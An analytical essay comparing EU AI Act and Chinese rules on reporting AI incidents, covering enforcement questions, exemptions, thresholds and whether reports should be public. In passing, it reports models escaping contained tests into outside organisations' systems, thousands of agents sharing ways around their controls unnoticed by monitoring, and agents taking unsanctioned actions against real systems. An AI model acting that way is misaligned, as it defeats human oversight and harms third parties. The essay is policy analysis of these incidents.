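The dispute over the Hugging Face breach is mainly about Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of AI that is not yet on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters concludes that this exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting rules. OpenAI's account supports that view, since the company attributed the breach mainly to the research model it had never released.

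By contrast, the lawyers Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider this incident reportable, but they warn that future ones may not be. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so its provider had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

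The stronger argument is that the exemption does not protect OpenAI. Article 2(8) covers tests before a model reaches the market, and one of the two models was already on the market. Article 3(49) includes indirect causes, so the released model need not have caused most of the damage. OpenAI would have had a much better defence if only the unreleased model had taken part.

Whether the harm was serious enough is a harder question. No one was injured, and the definition in Article 3(49) doesn't mention cyberattacks. A break-in therefore has to qualify as serious harm to property or, if it exposed personal data, as a breach of fundamental rights. The Code is clearer because it sets a specific deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. A company that had signed the Code had good reason to report the breach even if its lawyers doubted that it met the Article 3(49) definition.

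Arnold and Llerena were writing about state laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the title of their article does not show that they side with Küsters. Three of the four kinds of incident in those laws require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena object that if a law covers only enormous losses, officials learn little that they would not have known anyway. They would prefer companies to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. The EU definition does not require losses that large, but it also excludes warning signs that have not yet led to harm.

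The wiki is a better example of that gap. Euronews (2026) describes misalignment incidents, in which a model acts in ways its developer did not intend, as serious incidents that companies must report. Fortune (2026) writes only that EU law "may" have required disclosure. The Next Web doubts that it did, because nobody had shown any theft or measurable harm. OpenAI had treated the wiki as misalignment and the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that the wiki does not fit cleanly into either of the Code's relevant categories.

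The doubters have the better case on the wording of Article 3(49), because 18,000 unwanted messages on a dormant website are hard to call serious harm to property. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly which obligation the report was meant to meet, or whether the model behind the agents was on the market. Still, a regulator would surely want to know that thousands of agents had been sharing ways around their controls, even if the website's owner lost nothing.

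If OpenAI did have a duty to report the wiki, it may have done so too late. The agents were active in the spring, and Reuters found that the company's leaders knew weeks before they said anything publicly. They may have told the Commission before the public, but only the date of the report would show that.

Euractiv took the missing RubyGems report as a sign that OpenAI might be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly. That is plausible, but under a narrow interpretation OpenAI would have had little reason to report the wiki incident. It may instead have reported whatever attracted the most attention. In mid-September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment faster and disclosed more cases, which could make its future reporting decisions easier to predict.

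### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new enforcement powers in August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("The EU asks AI developers to detail their safety practices") reports that the Commission demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

In October the AI Office turned to the summer's incidents, which included OpenAI's breach and a case in which an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and got into the systems of three outside organisations. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office thought they were insufficient. Henna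 Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

By November the Commission had asked for more information, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

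The Commission would have had less need to ask about the number of incidents if the companies had reported every one, which shows how much the system depends on them. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the wiki takeover. GovAI adds that EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation after an incident. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

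Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures. She argues that these powers are not enough, because companies do not have to disclose decisions such as what they counted as "safe" or when they stopped testing. Incident reports have the same problem, since a company first decides for itself whether an event was serious.

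The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the rules on general-purpose models. The same limit applies to refusing corrective measures or supplying incomplete information, so a company could be fined as much for answering the Commission's questions evasively as for failing to report an incident.

The AI Office can fine providers of the systems it supervises under Article 75 for breaking any applicable provision. Once the duty to report serious incidents under Article 75(1a) takes effect, this would include failing to report one. The usual maximum is again 3% or €15 million. The Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that ignores an order.

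By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fines. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

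Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. Assessing risks is a separate duty under Article 55, and the Commission could pursue a breach of it without proving that either company reported too late. It would still have to overcome the exemption for research and testing, which lawyers had raised in October.

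## The same incidents under Chinese and EU rules

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California has since passed its own law. The Chinese and EU rules cover quite different events, as the five examples in the table show.

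The table assumes that the EU company also built the model behind its chatbot, and that the model is powerful enough to be classified as having systemic risk. If an ordinary chatbot ran on a smaller model, the AI Act would not require the company to report any of the five incidents. The AI Act deadlines in the table come from the voluntary Code of Practice.

| Incident | Rules | Report due? | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Must the company tell users? | Must it tell the public? |
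|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult to one user | China | No | – | – | Only a reply to a complaint | No |
| | EU AI Act | No | – | – | No | No |
| Banned political text with 40,000 readers | China | Yes | Chatbot provider to the CAC or another "relevant" department | None fixed | No | No |
| | EU AI Act | No | – | – | No | No |
| False claim that a named businessman took bribes | China | Probably | Chatbot provider to the same departments | None fixed | Only a reply to a complaint | No |
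| | EU AI Act | Possibly | Model provider to the AI Office | 15 days | No | No |
| Suicide of a user who depended on a companion chatbot | China | Only if the chatbot wrote something illegal, such as encouragement | Chatbot provider to the same departments | None fixed | An emergency contact, if the provider noticed the crisis in time | No |
| | EU AI Act | Yes, if the model may have contributed | Model provider to the AI Office | 10 days | No | No |
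| Leak of just over a million users' chats | China, Cyber Incident Measures | Yes | Chatbot provider to the provincial CAC | 4 hours | No | No |
| | China, Personal Information Protection Law | Yes | Company to the personal information authorities | No fixed number of hours | Yes, unless its measures prevent harm | No |
| | EU AI Act | Possibly | Model provider to the AI Office | 5 or 15 days | No | No |
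| | EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Company to the national data protection authority | 72 hours | Yes, if the risk is high | Only if contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort |

### Illegal content and serious harm

A Chinese provider must report the banned political text because Article 14 of the Interim Measures applies to illegal content whether or not it hurts anyone. An EU provider would not have to report it, because it caused none of the four harms in the definition of a serious incident. Even text that a member state bans, such as Holocaust denial in Germany, would not be a serious incident just because it was illegal.

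The EU reporting duty is broader than China's in the suicide case. It depends on whether the model contributed to the death, so months of flattery that kept the user away from her friends could count even if no single message was illegal. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a reasonable suspicion of a causal link, without proof, is enough to start the 10-day reporting period.

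The Companion Measures require the provider to contact someone close to a user who writes explicitly of suicide, and the AI Act has no such duty. The Chinese rules therefore have a better chance of preventing her death, though the EU rules are more likely to make a regulator ask what the chatbot did if she dies.

Neither system requires providers to report isolated insults like those Yuanbao sent in January 2026. If abuse caused a breakdown that put the user in hospital, the provider would have 15 days to report it under EU rules, because the deadlines listed by act legal expressly include serious harm to mental health. In China, Article 14 would probably apply too.

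The false bribery claim is harder to classify under EU law. None of the four harms is damage to reputation, and defamation is mostly a matter for national law. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the claim is inaccurate personal data and so breaches the GDPR, which protects a fundamental right, but a company could easily conclude the opposite. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has widely criticised the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined. The claim is easier to classify under Chinese law because it very probably infringes the businessman's reputation.

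Neither system requires the company to tell the businessman. He also falls outside the main focus of the European Commission's reporting template. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the template focuses narrowly on harmed users, whereas the OECD's framework also covers other groups, such as children and businesses.

The leak is the only one of the five incidents that clearly requires a report under both Chinese and EU rules, and the only one where a company may have to tell all the affected users. These duties come mainly from privacy and cybersecurity laws that were not written for chatbots. The AI Act adds little, because a thief can copy a database of chats without the model malfunctioning.

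Other countries also rely on older laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied the EU and 19 countries that have no leading AI developer, and found that duties to report AI incidents mostly use channels borrowed from other areas of regulation. China was not in the sample, but its four-hour deadline fits the pattern. Borrowed channels work well for familiar events such as data leaks but are much less useful for harm that only a chatbot would cause.

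### Who decides that an incident is reportable

China checks public chatbots before launch. Officials can also step in quickly afterwards, as they did with the companion app EchoMe, and don't have to wait for proof of harm. The EU has no comparable pre-launch approval for ordinary chatbots. After an incident, it relies first on the provider to judge whether the harm was serious and whether its model contributed.

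But China also depends on companies more than this contrast suggests. A provider has to "discover" illegal output before it must report it, and it chooses the initial grade of a cybersecurity incident. The regulator also has other sources of information, including its own tests, inspections and users' complaints. These are most useful for banned content, because an official can recognise it from a screenshot, which would reveal much less about why a user who had become dependent on a chatbot died.

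The EU's reporting duty is also weaker when one company builds the model and another runs the chatbot, because consumers usually complain to the business they deal with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency, with some telling more than one. If a start-up runs a companion app on another company's model and a user dies, the family will probably write to the start-up, but the duty to report the death falls on the model's developer. China's rules place the duty on the company that offers the chatbot, which is more likely to receive the complaint.

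Monitoring software can't fully replace such letters. After a user's suicide, the provider's logs may show only that the user stopped writing. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were service failures, which software can detect more easily than a user's growing isolation.

Vague thresholds also give companies room to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers, facing unclear rules on handing over documents about safety defects, denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One carmaker later recalled cars for the problem it had disputed.

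Exceptions can have the same effect. Some American states exempted leaks of encrypted data from reporting, and companies used this exception even when thieves had also stolen the key. Research by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. China exempts leaks whose harm the company has prevented, and the GDPR exempts leaks unlikely to put people at risk. In both cases, the company is the first to judge whether the exception applies. Regulators should therefore ask for the evidence behind a decision not to notify users.

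### Small failures and near misses

The EU's high threshold keeps trivial reports away from the AI Office, but it also hides patterns. Suppose a chatbot recommends slightly wrong doses of a common medicine to 500 people, and each feels ill for a day. No single case is serious, and the Act has no rule on whether to count them together. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and others, who found that both the EU and Californian rules have this gap and lack any duty to report near misses.

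Sidhu and colleagues say it is still unsettled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model when that harm is spread over many people or products. A sensible rule for the medicine case would be to treat repeats of the same fault as one incident and judge its seriousness by the total harm. The provider would then have to look for related cases before deciding that it had nothing to report.

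Article 14 has no minimum level of seriousness, so it could instead lead to far too many reports. But the wrong doses would still go unreported if officials regard them as merely inaccurate.

Near misses are valuable because they are common and people can learn from them without anyone being hurt. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows whether these proportions hold for chatbots. If a companion app encouraged ten users to kill themselves and none was physically hurt, the messages would still reveal a dangerous fault. Article 14 would probably cover them because the encouragement itself is illegal. The EU definition would cover them only if they had seriously harmed the users' mental health or breached their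 fundamental rights.

### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and identified seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. They discuss China only briefly, but their framework can be applied to the Chinese and EU rules as follows.

| Choice | China | EU AI Act |
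|---|---|---|
| Goal: learning or accountability | Mainly control and accountability | Both |
| Who reports to whom | Chatbot providers to the CAC and other agencies; users can also complain | Providers of the most capable models to the AI Office |
| Type of incident | Illegal content and security incidents, under separate rules | Safety, rights and some security incidents, under one definition |
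| How far the danger has developed | Illegal output counts without harm; cybersecurity incidents need actual harm | Actual harm |
| Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory | Mandatory, with deadlines in a voluntary code |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | The regulator | The regulator |
| What happens afterwards | Correction and possible penalties | Questions, corrective measures and possible fines |

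The goal of an incident reporting system affects most of the other choices in its design. A system for learning needs people to admit mistakes freely, while a system for accountability has to be able to punish them. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals, because a company that expects a fine has a reason to keep quiet. They suggest a separate system for each goal.

The European Commission wants Article 73 to detect risks early, ensure accountability, enable quick action and build public trust. These are a lot of goals for one form to serve, especially when the authority that receives it can also start an investigation. Sidhu and colleagues found no consensus on whether a report should contain enough detail to explain an incident or only flag it for investigators.

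The Chinese cybersecurity rules and the EU's Code both allow reporting in stages, which can serve both purposes. But staged reporting does not reassure a company that fears its final report will be used as evidence against it.

### The World Internet Conference's assessment

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) is the most recent comparison that includes China. It assessed how well 24 countries were prepared for risks from advanced AI as of 31 August 2026. Only about a quarter had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, while about two-thirds had them for setting standards.

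To count as stable, a country needed an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and a published official record since 2024 of receiving or handling a specific case. General cybersecurity and data protection rules did not count, so China's four-hour system probably did not either. EU rules counted for France, Germany and Italy.

The written findings do not discuss China's incident reporting separately, and China could either meet or fail the published criteria. Article 14 is a legal duty, and the CAC's September notice about four character platforms might count as a record of handling a case. It is less clear whether China has an official channel specifically for AI incidents. The assessors also answered "no" whenever they found no public evidence, so a regulator that handled hundreds of reports in secret could get the same answer as one that received none.

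Two of the report's three co-leads work at Chinese institutions, and the contributors include people from state-linked bodies such as the China Internet Network Information Center and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Baidu and Alibaba Cloud, which have their own reporting duties, also took part. The third co-lead, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, chairs the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act, according to Uuk. The report states that it does not represent any country's position.

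Its general finding is believable because it makes no one look good and is consistent with other research. It is much weaker evidence about China, because contributors with these ties had little reason to ask publicly how the CAC uses the reports it receives.

The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident by its consequences, such as physical injury, disrupted infrastructure, infringed rights or lost property. This definition is much closer to the EU's than to Article 14. A suicide linked to a companion app would qualify, but a banned slogan that harmed nobody might not. Some Chinese experts evidently accept a harm-based definition, even though China's main reporting duty for chatbots does not use one.

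### Should incident reports be public?

Neither system requires companies to publish ordinary chatbot incidents. There are good arguments for keeping at least part of a report confidential.

The argument with the most evidence is that protecting incident reports encourages candour. The American Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, which has no power to punish airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally can't use them for enforcement. Wei and Heim also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Fear of lawsuits can also lead companies to keep fewer records, which leaves investigators with less to study.

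But confidentiality alone does not guarantee cooperation. When American regulators copied the aviation system for railways, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing, because they compete fiercely and already share little about their models.

Security is another reason for caution, because a detailed account of how someone stole a million chats could help others attack companies with the same flaw. A report on the suicide would also contain some of the most private things the woman ever wrote. Removing her name might not be enough to protect her privacy, since Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers identified people from supposedly anonymous data.

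One argument for publishing incidents is that other companies can learn from them. If one company finds that long chains of corrections make its chatbot abusive, others can test for the same fault. Wei and Heim distinguish this kind of fault from security flaws, which a company can often patch and which are risky to describe in public. A model's harmful behaviour is probabilistic and harder to remove, so sharing information about it matters more. Publishing how often Yuanbao had insulted people would carry little risk.

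Companies and governments can disclose such incidents voluntarily. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed 19 cases, across ten test runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned actions against real systems or people.

Publishing incident reports also helps outsiders judge the regulator. If reports are confidential, the public cannot check whether officials acted on a warning. Wei and Heim warn that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. This risk is greater in China than in the EU, because the CAC accepts a chatbot's filing before launch, and a serious failure might suggest that the CAC tested the chatbot poorly.

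The evidence that reporting changes companies' behaviour is less direct. Kesari found that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. This supports requiring companies to report to a regulator that can punish them, but it does not show that public disclosure would achieve more.

The aviation reporting system, often cited in defence of secrecy, keeps reporters' names confidential but regularly tells the industry about hazards. The Chinese and EU rules do neither. Companies must identify themselves to an authority that can penalise them, and other developers have no right to learn from the reports. The argument that secrecy encourages candour is therefore a weak defence of the present rules. It would be stronger if regulators promised not to punish companies for voluntarily reporting near misses.

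Regulators could publish regular summaries instead of the incident reports. A summary could give the number of incidents of each type, their known causes and the fixes, but leave out names, conversations and unfixed flaws. For the false bribery claim, the company would also have to contact the businessman privately, because a statistic would not help him. Uuk reports that the AI Office took a small step in this direction in November, when it gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups, an overview of developments that covered incidents.

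Publishing summaries would be politically harder in China for the content its rules treat as most serious. The CAC could report without much embarrassment how many chatbots had insulted users or invented medical advice. But a count of banned political answers would show how often the controls fail, and describing those answers would repeat what the rules are meant to suppress.
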